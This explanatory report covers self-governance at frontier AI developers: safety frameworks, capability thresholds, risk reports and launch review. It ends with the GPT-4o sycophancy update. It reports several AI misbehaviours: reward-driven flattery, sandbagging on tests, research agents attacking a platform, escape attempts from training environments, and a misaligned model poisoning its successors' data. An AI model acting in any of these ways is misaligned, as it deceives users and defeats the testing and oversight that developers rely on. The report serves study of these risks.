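# Self-governance by frontier AI developers: long-term risk, product review and the role of the state

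## What is self-governance, and why do long-term risk and product review pull apart?

Self-governance means the rules, offices and checks that an AI company uses to oversee its own AI systems, whether or not a law requires them. It matters most at the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their models are general-purpose, so the same model can draft a letter, keep a lonely person company, look for flaws in a bank's software or help to build its own successor. One company may therefore have to think about both a bad conversation this week and an attack on a power grid two years from now, and it writes most of the rules for both.

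### One model, from training to daily use

To build a model, staff first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, images and other data. They then use it to train a neural network, a set of numerical connections whose strengths (the "weights") are adjusted slightly after each mistake. This first stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

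The company's few but large decisions at this point are what to leave out of the data, how big a run to pay for, and when to begin. Researchers have shown that filtering the data can keep a model from picking up knowledge about biological threats. A company can also delay the run. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that his company had put off pre-training its next model for six weeks, according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan reprinted as *AI leaders beg* (2026).

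Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but no consistent way of behaving. Developers then refine it, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check that a proof or program is correct. The company chooses what to reward, and a careless choice can encourage bad behaviour. If raters like being told they are right, for example, the training rewards flattery. Developers usually alternate between training and testing at this stage, so they can repeatedly change the reward, return to an earlier version or stop.

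The next stage is internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model for its own work, often before any public release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists tasks such as AI research, software engineering, generating training data and testing other models. OpenAI's researchers, for instance, used the company's coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. The developer decides which employees get access, how long the model may act without a human check, which actions are off limits and what the logs record.

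Outsiders see very little of how developers use their models internally. When a public product malfunctions, people notice and the company often responds. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use sends no such signal. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) described governance of internal use as apparently absent. That is no longer quite true, because a California law, SB 53, now requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries. The timing of risk assessments is still contentious, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) advises OpenAI to evaluate these risks before broad internal use "rather than after".

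At launch the model becomes part of a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. The company decides whether to release the model, to whom, with which tools and with which safeguards (measures that reduce the chance or size of harm). It also decides whether people can download the weights or only use the model through the company's servers. If the model stays on its servers, the company can later watch for misuse, block an account, tighten a filter, retrain the model or withdraw it, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

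Products also keep changing after launch. Developers collect complaints and usage data and retrain the model in small steps, and users find new things to do with it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Self-governance, industry standards and law

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese writes in *Regulation's Four Core Components* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) that any regulation has a regulator, a target, a command and consequences, and that self-regulation differs only in who the regulator is. In self-governance the company, rather than a legislature or an agency, writes the rule, applies it to its own staff and systems, and decides what happens when someone breaks it.

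Industry-wide standards sit between them. Lad and Caldwell (2009), in *Collaborative Standards, Voluntary Codes and Industry Self-regulation*, describe how an industry-level organisation, such as a trade association, sets and enforces rules for its members. American nuclear operators founded such an organisation, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in December 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* presents it as a model for AI. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with its main rivals, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, names FINRA, which oversees American brokers, as the template. *Self-regulating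 industry behavior* (1992) identifies two problems with such schemes. Free riders enjoy the industry's better reputation without contributing to it, and antitrust law limits what competitors may agree among themselves.

Self-governance and law overlap more than the definitions suggest. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow their own frameworks for catastrophic risk, and they answer to the state if they don't. Lawyers call this management-based regulation.

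The main reasons to leave so much to the companies are what they know and how fast they can act. They see a model months before anyone else does, and the systems they run internally are often more capable than those on sale. They know what went into the training data, which problems came up during development and how the model did on unpublished tests. They can also change a filter on their own servers within hours, whereas major legislation typically takes years and the best systems improve noticeably from month to month. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny, are wary of relying entirely on governments for the necessary expertise and agility.

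The main objection to self-governance is that the company checking a product also gains from releasing it. Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, concluded from their time there that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Their evidence is two people's experience of one company, but the pressure is general, because a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to one that does not. Some developers' leaders now argue similarly, including Amodei, who wrote in November 2026 that only a legal mandate could ensure that every company complies. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that large companies could afford to follow the rules but start-ups could not. Sacks may be right about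 who would bear the cost, but his objection to the plan does not resolve the conflict of interest.

The argument from knowledge is a good reason for companies to run the tests and keep the ability to shut their systems down, but a poor reason to let them alone judge the results, particularly since they create part of the knowledge gap themselves. Companies have legitimate secrets, but they also choose how much to disclose. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law professor Ellen Aprill says that outsiders struggle to judge how well such a company is governed because it has to make so little public.

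### Two tasks under one roof

Self-governance has to cover both product-level review and long-term strategic risk, which differ more than they appear to. In product-level review, a company examines one model or feature, in the form people will use, before and after launch. Long-term strategic risk is severe harm that depends on where AI capability or the company's position is heading, and not only on what today's product does.

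A chatbot that flatters its users is a typical problem for product review. It might agree with a bad business plan, or tell an unwell person that the neighbours really are spying on him. An example for the long-term task is a future model that could carry out a major cyberattack, such as one on a city's water supply, from planning to execution with hardly any human help. Such a model may not be far off. Live Science reports that a rogue AI has already hacked a government healthcare website in Australia.

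Product review and long-term risk work differ first in their timing. Reviewers of the chatbot work in the weeks before launch and the months after it, with a product they can already use. Preparation for the cyberattack model has to start before that model exists, because by the time a test reveals the ability, the company has already paid for the training run and employees may be using the result. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that before the final training run, a company can work out how an attack would unfold, decide how much risk is tolerable, and set the test scores that will trigger stronger safeguards. Only the measurements and an open-ended search for unexpected risks have to wait for the model itself.

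Long-term risk and product review also differ in their evidence, because product reviewers can look at what has already happened. OpenAI has reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that about 0.07% show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the second group at roughly 490,000 people a week, which implies about a million in the first. These figures do not show whether the chatbot caused the problems, since vulnerable people may use it more, and the evidence so far does not clearly show that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem. But they come from real conversations, which reveal things that tests miss. In one experiment, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to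 make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

Forecasters can't count attacks by a model that doesn't exist yet, so they have to use proxies, and the difficulty is choosing good ones. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts which hacking tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's odds of planting malware in a large American company by ten percentage points. Success on those tasks then serves as a proxy for the danger. But the experts may pick the wrong tasks, and models have sometimes performed worse in tests than in other settings. Even a striking result can be hard to interpret. In late November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack would need an impractical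 amount of computing power, but cryptographers still formed an emergency group to examine it.

The harm also falls on different people. A chatbot's flattery mostly hurts its user, a customer who can complain, leave or sue. (Customers who enjoy the flattery may do none of these, so a company that listens only to satisfied users won't learn of the harm.) A cyberattack on a water supply hurts people who may never have used the model or dealt with its maker. Companies have less reason to spend money on preventing harm to strangers, especially when the harm is delayed or hard to trace. The division isn't perfect, since an image generator that produces fake nude pictures is an ordinary product whose victims are third parties.

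Last, some mistakes can be undone. If an update makes the chatbot fawn over users, the company can restore the earlier version, though it cannot undo harm already done. A cautious team can therefore release a feature to a few people, watch for problems and fix them. This method depends on early failures being small and visible. With a model capable of a major attack, the first visible failure might be the attack itself, and restoring an earlier version does not help once thieves have copied the weights. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model doing AI research inside the company could also poison the training data of its successors.

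A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence about the other. A model can be tactful with every user and also very good at breaking into networks, and a model that is bad at hacking can still feed a user's delusions. A company has to do both kinds of work with the same people and machines. Red teams, the specialists who try to make a model misbehave, need expertise, time and access to the model. If they spend a week testing how it responds to suicidal users, they can't spend that week on malware. Demanding tests of autonomous work require a lot of computing power, which the company could otherwise use for training or paying customers.

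Senior managers' attention may be the scarcest resource. They probably deal with launches and complaints before long-term risks, because launches have deadlines and complaints come from identifiable people. Companies' written safety policies have the opposite bias. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' safety frameworks, their published policies on severe risks, as of December 2025. The most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A few of the companies list manipulation, but none lists emotional dependence on a chatbot.

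## How can a company prepare for risks its present models do not pose?

Although a company cannot know when one of its models will first be able to help a novice make a biological weapon, it can decide beforehand how it would detect this ability and what it would then have to do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced safety frameworks based on this idea in 2023. Anthropic adopted the first one that September, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks.

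### From a harm to a safeguard

A company starts a framework by naming a severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines this as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff then work out how someone could use an AI model to cause that harm, which is called threat modelling. Most would-be attackers today get stuck at some step because they lack the skill, time or money. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model would get them past that step. The company then picks tests that would reveal this ability, decides which safeguards are required once a model has it, and names the people who judge whether the results and the safeguards are good enough.

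Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to the harm and a test that measures the danger accurately. The harm must be severe, and it must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. This last criterion excludes most harms that build up slowly, which probably helps explain why the framework does not cover emotional dependence on a chatbot. The framework does not cover persuasion either. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI handles that risk through its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

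*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an if-then rule for matching safeguards to test results: if a model's results pass one threshold, the safeguards must pass another. Both thresholds depend on the company's tolerance for risk, which its framework should state as a probability and a severity of harm. The thresholds need a margin because dangerous abilities can turn up unexpectedly. If the safeguards cannot meet their threshold, the company should stop development or release until they can.

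All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include safeguards for released models, and eleven include measures to protect model weights. Only nine set conditions for holding back a release, and only eight set conditions for halting development.

### One threshold worked through

Biological weapons are a good example because Anthropic already applies the safeguards in question. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the harm as an attack with a known chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

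Most people who might want to commit such an attack do not know how. They would have to make or obtain the agent and then deploy it, and a lack of expertise can stop them at either stage. A model could supply that expertise. The attacker might get around the model's refusals with a jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests so that the model answers them, or someone might steal the weights and train the refusals away. Anthropic worries mainly about large numbers of people having an unguarded model, and it thinks a jailbreak that works on almost any question is more likely to cause this than theft.

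A model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to get and use such a weapon. OpenAI's equivalent, the "High" level for biology, counts only help beyond what a novice could get from the tools available in 2021. A model that merely repeats what textbooks and search engines already provide adds little danger. The baseline year is fixed because each new model might seem to add only a little when compared with last year's chatbot.

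Nobody can safely run a real biological attack to see whether a model helps, so the tests have to be indirect. According to METR, Anthropic ran uplift trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to measure how much access to the model helps novices. It also measured how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and tested it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. Uplift trials probably come closest to the real danger because they involve people attempting a task, but the task is a stand-in and the participants have limited time.

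Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities if the testers don't draw them out fully. In the public log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. A fixed list of tests can also miss new dangers, and Anthropic's most accurate tests kept changing. In October 2024 the company therefore replaced its list with a requirement that staff make a positive case that a model was still far enough below the threshold.

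Once a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic promises to keep up what it calls ASL-3 protections. When the company described its plans for them in 2024, it had four layers in mind for the product:

1. Access controls, so that only vetted users with a good reason get looser safeguards.
2. Classifiers, AI models that read requests and answers as they appear and block dangerous ones.
3. Slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model.
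4. A procedure for finding and patching new jailbreaks, with payments to outsiders who report them.

To protect the weights, the plans included requiring several people to authorise access and planting decoy files to catch intruders. Together, the measures must support the argument that neither the product nor stolen weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

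A company needs different safeguards when the attacker changes. Anthropic's next biological threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The attacker would be a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, which could use the model instead of recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. Classifiers that stop an amateur may not stop such a team, and the model's weights need much stronger protection.

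Anthropic's own specialists draft the risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether it is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake that helps to choose the board, normally receive the result afterwards, but they must approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

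Even with all of this in place, a safeguard can be off. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon classifiers had not been running on 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Contractors are presumably less worrying than anonymous users. But the company had foreseen the danger, set the threshold and built the classifiers, and it still failed at the more routine task of making sure they were on everywhere.

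### The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The second version of OpenAI's framework, published in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It sets two capability levels for each area. A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level opens a new kind of route. For example, an expert could use it to create a dangerous new pathogen, or it could break into well-defended systems when given only a general goal. At this level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what to do, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees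 them.

Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, objected that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. Less than a year and a half later, in September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity, as its *Path to Astra* records.

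OpenAI also keeps a list of "research categories", abilities that it cannot yet measure well enough to track or that would mainly weaken its other defences. One is sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. If OpenAI finds sandbagging and cannot overcome it, it plans to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. This list is arguably the most forward-looking part of the framework, though it mostly commits the company to research.

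OpenAI still used the High and Critical levels in November 2026, when it rated its GPT-6 Cyber model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Much of its other practice had changed since the 2025 framework. In July, OpenAI's research agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In August, the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to revise the framework. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it required a safety review each time a model moved from research to internal use and from there to customers. It had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

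Anthropic rewrote its policy more thoroughly in version 3.0 (February 2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The new version drops the earlier pledge to hold back any model whose risks Anthropic could not keep acceptable. Its recommendations for the industry describe the argument a developer should be able to make at each threshold. They replace lists of required controls, which Anthropic had come to find "overly rigid". Four updates followed, the last of them version 3.4 on 8 July 2026.

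The new policy also created two kinds of public document. The first, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for improving safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic does not treat these goals as hard commitments, though the company says that missing them would reflect poorly on it. One goal was to build an in-house method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the hundreds of outsiders in its bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company achieved this on 6 October, almost three months early. Deadlines make success or failure easy to see, but Anthropic sets the goals and judges for itself whether it has met them.

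Every three to six months, Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report on its models, including the most worrying ones that only its staff use. The August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its argument about misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in eight claims. Roughly, the models probably can't do serious damage unnoticed, they probably don't have a hidden inclination to do so, and if they did, safeguards would probably catch much of what they tried. One claim is that the threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For instance, the models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, or might recognise more often that they are in a test.

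A company can use a report of this kind to disclose that it now rates a risk as higher. Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" after Claude models carried out cyberattacks during tests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Outsiders can also dispute the report's reasoning. METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

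Google DeepMind builds its Frontier Safety Framework around "critical capability levels". Each level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause a particular severe harm if nobody took precautions. According to METR, version 3.0 covers misuse, the automation of machine-learning research, and misalignment. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

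In September 2026 Google added lower tiers to watch beneath its weapons and misalignment levels and raised the security it requires for three types of dangerous capability (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Lower tiers make sense because a company warned only at the dangerous level has no time to prepare. Google also planned to move about 90 people who assess Gemini's risks from DeepMind to the unit that handles public policy, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*). That would put some distance between the assessors and the people who build the models, but it may not give the assessors more influence over releases.

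### What can a company foresee?

Thresholds only help if the company has thought of the right harms and can tell when a model is nearing a threshold. Companies usually find the harms through risk modelling, which traces how a model could lead to a harm and shows where protection matters. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that for biological weapons the main danger was a widely shared jailbreak, and that a few employees capable of stealing the weights hardly changed the risk. That decision is sensible if the risk model is right, but if it is wrong, the company has knowingly left a gap in its security.

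Risk modelling is weakest on dangers that nobody has imagined. Companies can look for these by giving testers an open brief, but Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

In a scenario exercise, people consider what they would do if a described event happened. Meta uses written threat scenarios in its framework, such as a small group with little skill managing complex laboratory work, and asks whether a model would uniquely enable them. Staff can also act out a scenario to check whether anyone knows who has the authority to shut a system down in the middle of the night. OpenAI runs a technical version, in which teams of its strongest models try to break out of the closed environments where it trains them. If they succeed, the company learns of a security flaw, but a failed attempt doesn't prove there are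 none.

A company can also plan for scenarios about its position relative to rivals. Anthropic has written that if it were clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it would delay development and release until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, as long as it kept a significant lead. If every rival with such a model had strong protections, Anthropic would match them, delaying if necessary. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and describing a scenario does not show how likely it is.

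Forecasts are supposed to warn a company of risks its present models do not pose, but Anthropic's experience with them is discouraging. To leave a safety buffer, its first policy called for testing early enough that a model would not cross a threshold unnoticed even after a sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for improvements in method). In practice, the tests could not support confident predictions. In one area, staff had not designed them to, and relied on observation and rough estimates instead. The 2024 version of the policy asks only for informal estimates. Anthropic thought the risk small at the time, because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Its August 2026 Risk Report lists a sudden change with scale among the things that could make its assessment wrong.

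A company can also watch for warning signs as they appear. This matters most in AI research, because models that speed up research could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026 it reported 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, included the 26% in a list of reasons for concern, according to thezvi. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, but the rise is large enough to suggest a real change.

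But the index measures who leads the work, while Anthropic's threshold is mostly about how fast AI improves. A company might hand a quarter of its research to a model and progress no faster because the remaining work or a shortage of chips limits its pace. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress reaches double its previous rate and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and better methods make each unit three times as effective, so that effective compute grows ninefold (3 × 3). At double the rate, two such years of progress would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

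Anthropic has twice revised this definition since February 2026. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if it would have been far slower without AI. The company admits that the definition "has proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI has a similar problem. One of its two signs of Critical self-improvement is that, for several months, a generation of model progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, so no one could confirm the acceleration until it had already lasted that long.

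In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had recognised a large acceleration in its own development only after it had happened, and might do so again, according to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تقر في وثيقة الاكتتاب بقربها من الذكاء الاصطناعي المحسِّن لنفسه*. The company added that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration, though no current model had, and that it was considering changes to the policy to keep people in control of development. Sceptics saw some marketing in this, and an AI company selling shares has reason to sound close to a breakthrough. But the admission about noticing late is harder to explain as marketing, because it hardly flatters the company.

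When the measurements are this poor, a company can take precautions before it is sure they are needed. Anthropic did so in a small way before its February rewrite. It had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier AI-research threshold, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

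### How much do the frameworks commit companies to?

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, give the most detailed answer. In December 2025 they graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, the supporting quotations and their reasons.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

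| Area | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Vague wording accounts for part of the result. Most companies write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or will act "as appropriate", and they often do not make clear who makes the final decision. Thresholds depend on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable definitions, and no company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Several measure their risk against competitors', which could let standards fall across the whole industry. On governance, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal audit, a unit independent of the teams it examines. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk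 officer was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that measure, and only G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned anything similar.

These grades are for documents, and Stelling and colleagues caution that written commitments may not match practice. They also note that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. A careful company with a short framework would score badly. The benchmark is also largely SaferAI's own, since it adapts the scheme of Campos and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the study. The grades also predate Anthropic's rewrite. Still, the 54% figure is hard to dismiss, because at least one competitor had already put each practice behind it in writing.

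Companies answer the charge of vagueness by saying that the science is young and that precise rules soon turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's history partly supports this. Its first policy required tests every three months, but staff found that they were rushing through evaluations instead of improving them, so the company changed the interval to six months. It had also planned to tighten safeguards once a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own, but later concluded that such a model would not yet be dangerous enough to need tighter safeguards.

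Anthropic could learn from its first policy because the policy was specific. When the company reviewed the policy's first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests did not establish the sixfold buffer. If the policy had required tests only "as appropriate", the company could not have identified any as late. A company that makes a vague promise has nothing to compare its conduct with, so it learns less from breaking the promise, and outsiders learn nothing.

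The need to learn also excuses some gaps better than others. It is a fair reason to leave test methods open, but it does not explain why a framework fails to name the person who can stop a release or to provide for internal audit, which other industries worked out long ago. Yet the typical company lags furthest behind its peers' best practice in governance, by 55 percentage points, compared with 22 in risk analysis, where the science is immature.

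A policy can be flexible and still be possible to check if the company publishes each change with its reason. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker over time without a clear justification, and that without a log outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment. Anthropic keeps such a log. Readers can see that the company lengthened the testing interval and narrowed its security standard, but also added a threshold for AI research and gave the Trust a say in choosing outside reviewers. They can also judge its reasons, including those for redefining the AI-research threshold twice while its models were getting closer to it.

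Anthropic's Risk Reports apply the same principle to its practices. The company has to describe its safeguards in each report and explain any notable departures from that description in the next. In the August report, it disclosed the missing bioweapon classifiers and downgraded its February verdict.

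## How is a single product reviewed before and after launch?

Companies review each product for faults that a safety framework does little to address, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice or agreeing with everything its user says. They evaluate the product before launch and monitor it afterwards. These are the last two of the four stages of safety work in OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025).

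### The steps of a launch review

A review should start with what the product is for and who will use it, because these determine what to test. A coding assistant for professionals and a homework helper for thirteen-year-olds need different tests, even though they can run on the same model. Designers describe the users they expect and study how people used earlier versions, but habits change. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that its safety work had not focused on this.

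Staff then run the model through fixed sets of questions, which OpenAI calls offline evaluations, and score the answers for qualities such as mathematics, coding and personality. These tests are easy to repeat, so staff can compare a new version with the old one question by question. But staff cannot learn from single questions how a conversation develops over weeks.

Some tests are "blocking", meaning a bad result stops the launch. In spring 2025 OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with users who wanted the model's help to do harm. The company also tested for deception and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch.

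Red teams look for failures that the fixed tests miss. When they make the model misbehave, they prove that the failure is possible and can show others how to reproduce it. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence, because more people will have more time to try after launch. Red teams also tend to overlook harms that need no attacker, such as a lonely user's growing reliance on a chatbot. OpenAI therefore has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, in what it calls "vibe checks". These testers can notice a problem that nobody has defined yet, but their impressions are hard to weigh against numerical test results.

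The last evidence before launch comes from a limited trial, usually an A/B test. The company gives the new version to a small share of users, keeps the old one for everyone else, and compares the two groups' ratings and usage. This tests the product on real users' problems, but a trial that measures satisfaction will miss harms that users enjoy, harms that build up slowly and harms to other people.

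Rare harms are also hard to see in average ratings. According to OpenAI figures from October 2025, cited by the Cyberbullying Research Center, ChatGPT had at least 800 million users, and more than 1.2 million of them discussed suicide with it each week. That is about one user in 670, so a trial with 10,000 people would include roughly 15 such users in a given week. Even if the new version handled all of their conversations about suicide badly, its average rating would hardly change.

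Someone then has to weigh the results and choose whether to launch, launch with limits, or send the model back for more work. This step produces no new evidence, but a poor decision can waste the earlier findings. The company needs a rule for conflicts, such as when trial users love a version that a few experienced testers distrust.

For a big launch, the developer publishes a system card, which reports the tests, risks and safeguards. A related model may get only an addendum, as GPT-6.1 Terra did in October 2026, according to the list of publications on OpenAI's *Safety* page. Outsiders can use a system card to compare the company's claims with their own experience of the model. But the company decides what to include, the card describes the model as it was at launch, and a smaller update may not get one.

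A company can also stage access by opening the product to a few people first or reserving its riskiest features for them. OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity features of its Astra model to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Staging reveals problems while few people can be harmed by them. However, vetted testers are not typical users, so their experience is a poor guide to how teenagers or fraudsters will use the product. The company also has to wait long enough between stages to learn from each one.

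After launch, staff watch ratings, complaints and automatic alerts. This is the most realistic evidence, but staff get it only after the product has reached the public, and users who are happy with a harmful answer don't complain. If staff find a serious fault, they can roll the product back to an earlier version, provided they have kept one ready.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. The April 2025 update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that sycophantic models exploit quirks in the people who rate them, which makes their answers look better without improving them.

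OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which came out within days, the company mainly blamed paying too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison had criticised that account as "relatively thin". He welcomed the longer one of 2 May and compared it to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails (Willison, 2025, *2nd May 2025*).

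The problem began in reinforcement learning, where OpenAI combines several reward signals. These might reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the result depends on how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so OpenAI had reason to think the signal would help, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

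A hypothetical example shows how changing the weights can produce flattery that nobody asked for. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. If that weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8.

The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Staff had tested these changes separately, and each had looked like an improvement. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally does so.

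The results of the review before launch were mostly good. Offline evaluations, including those for behaviour, looked fine, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the launch process did not yet include that work.

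The expert testers came closest to finding the fault. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about changes in its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update that had scored well. It released the update because trial users had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

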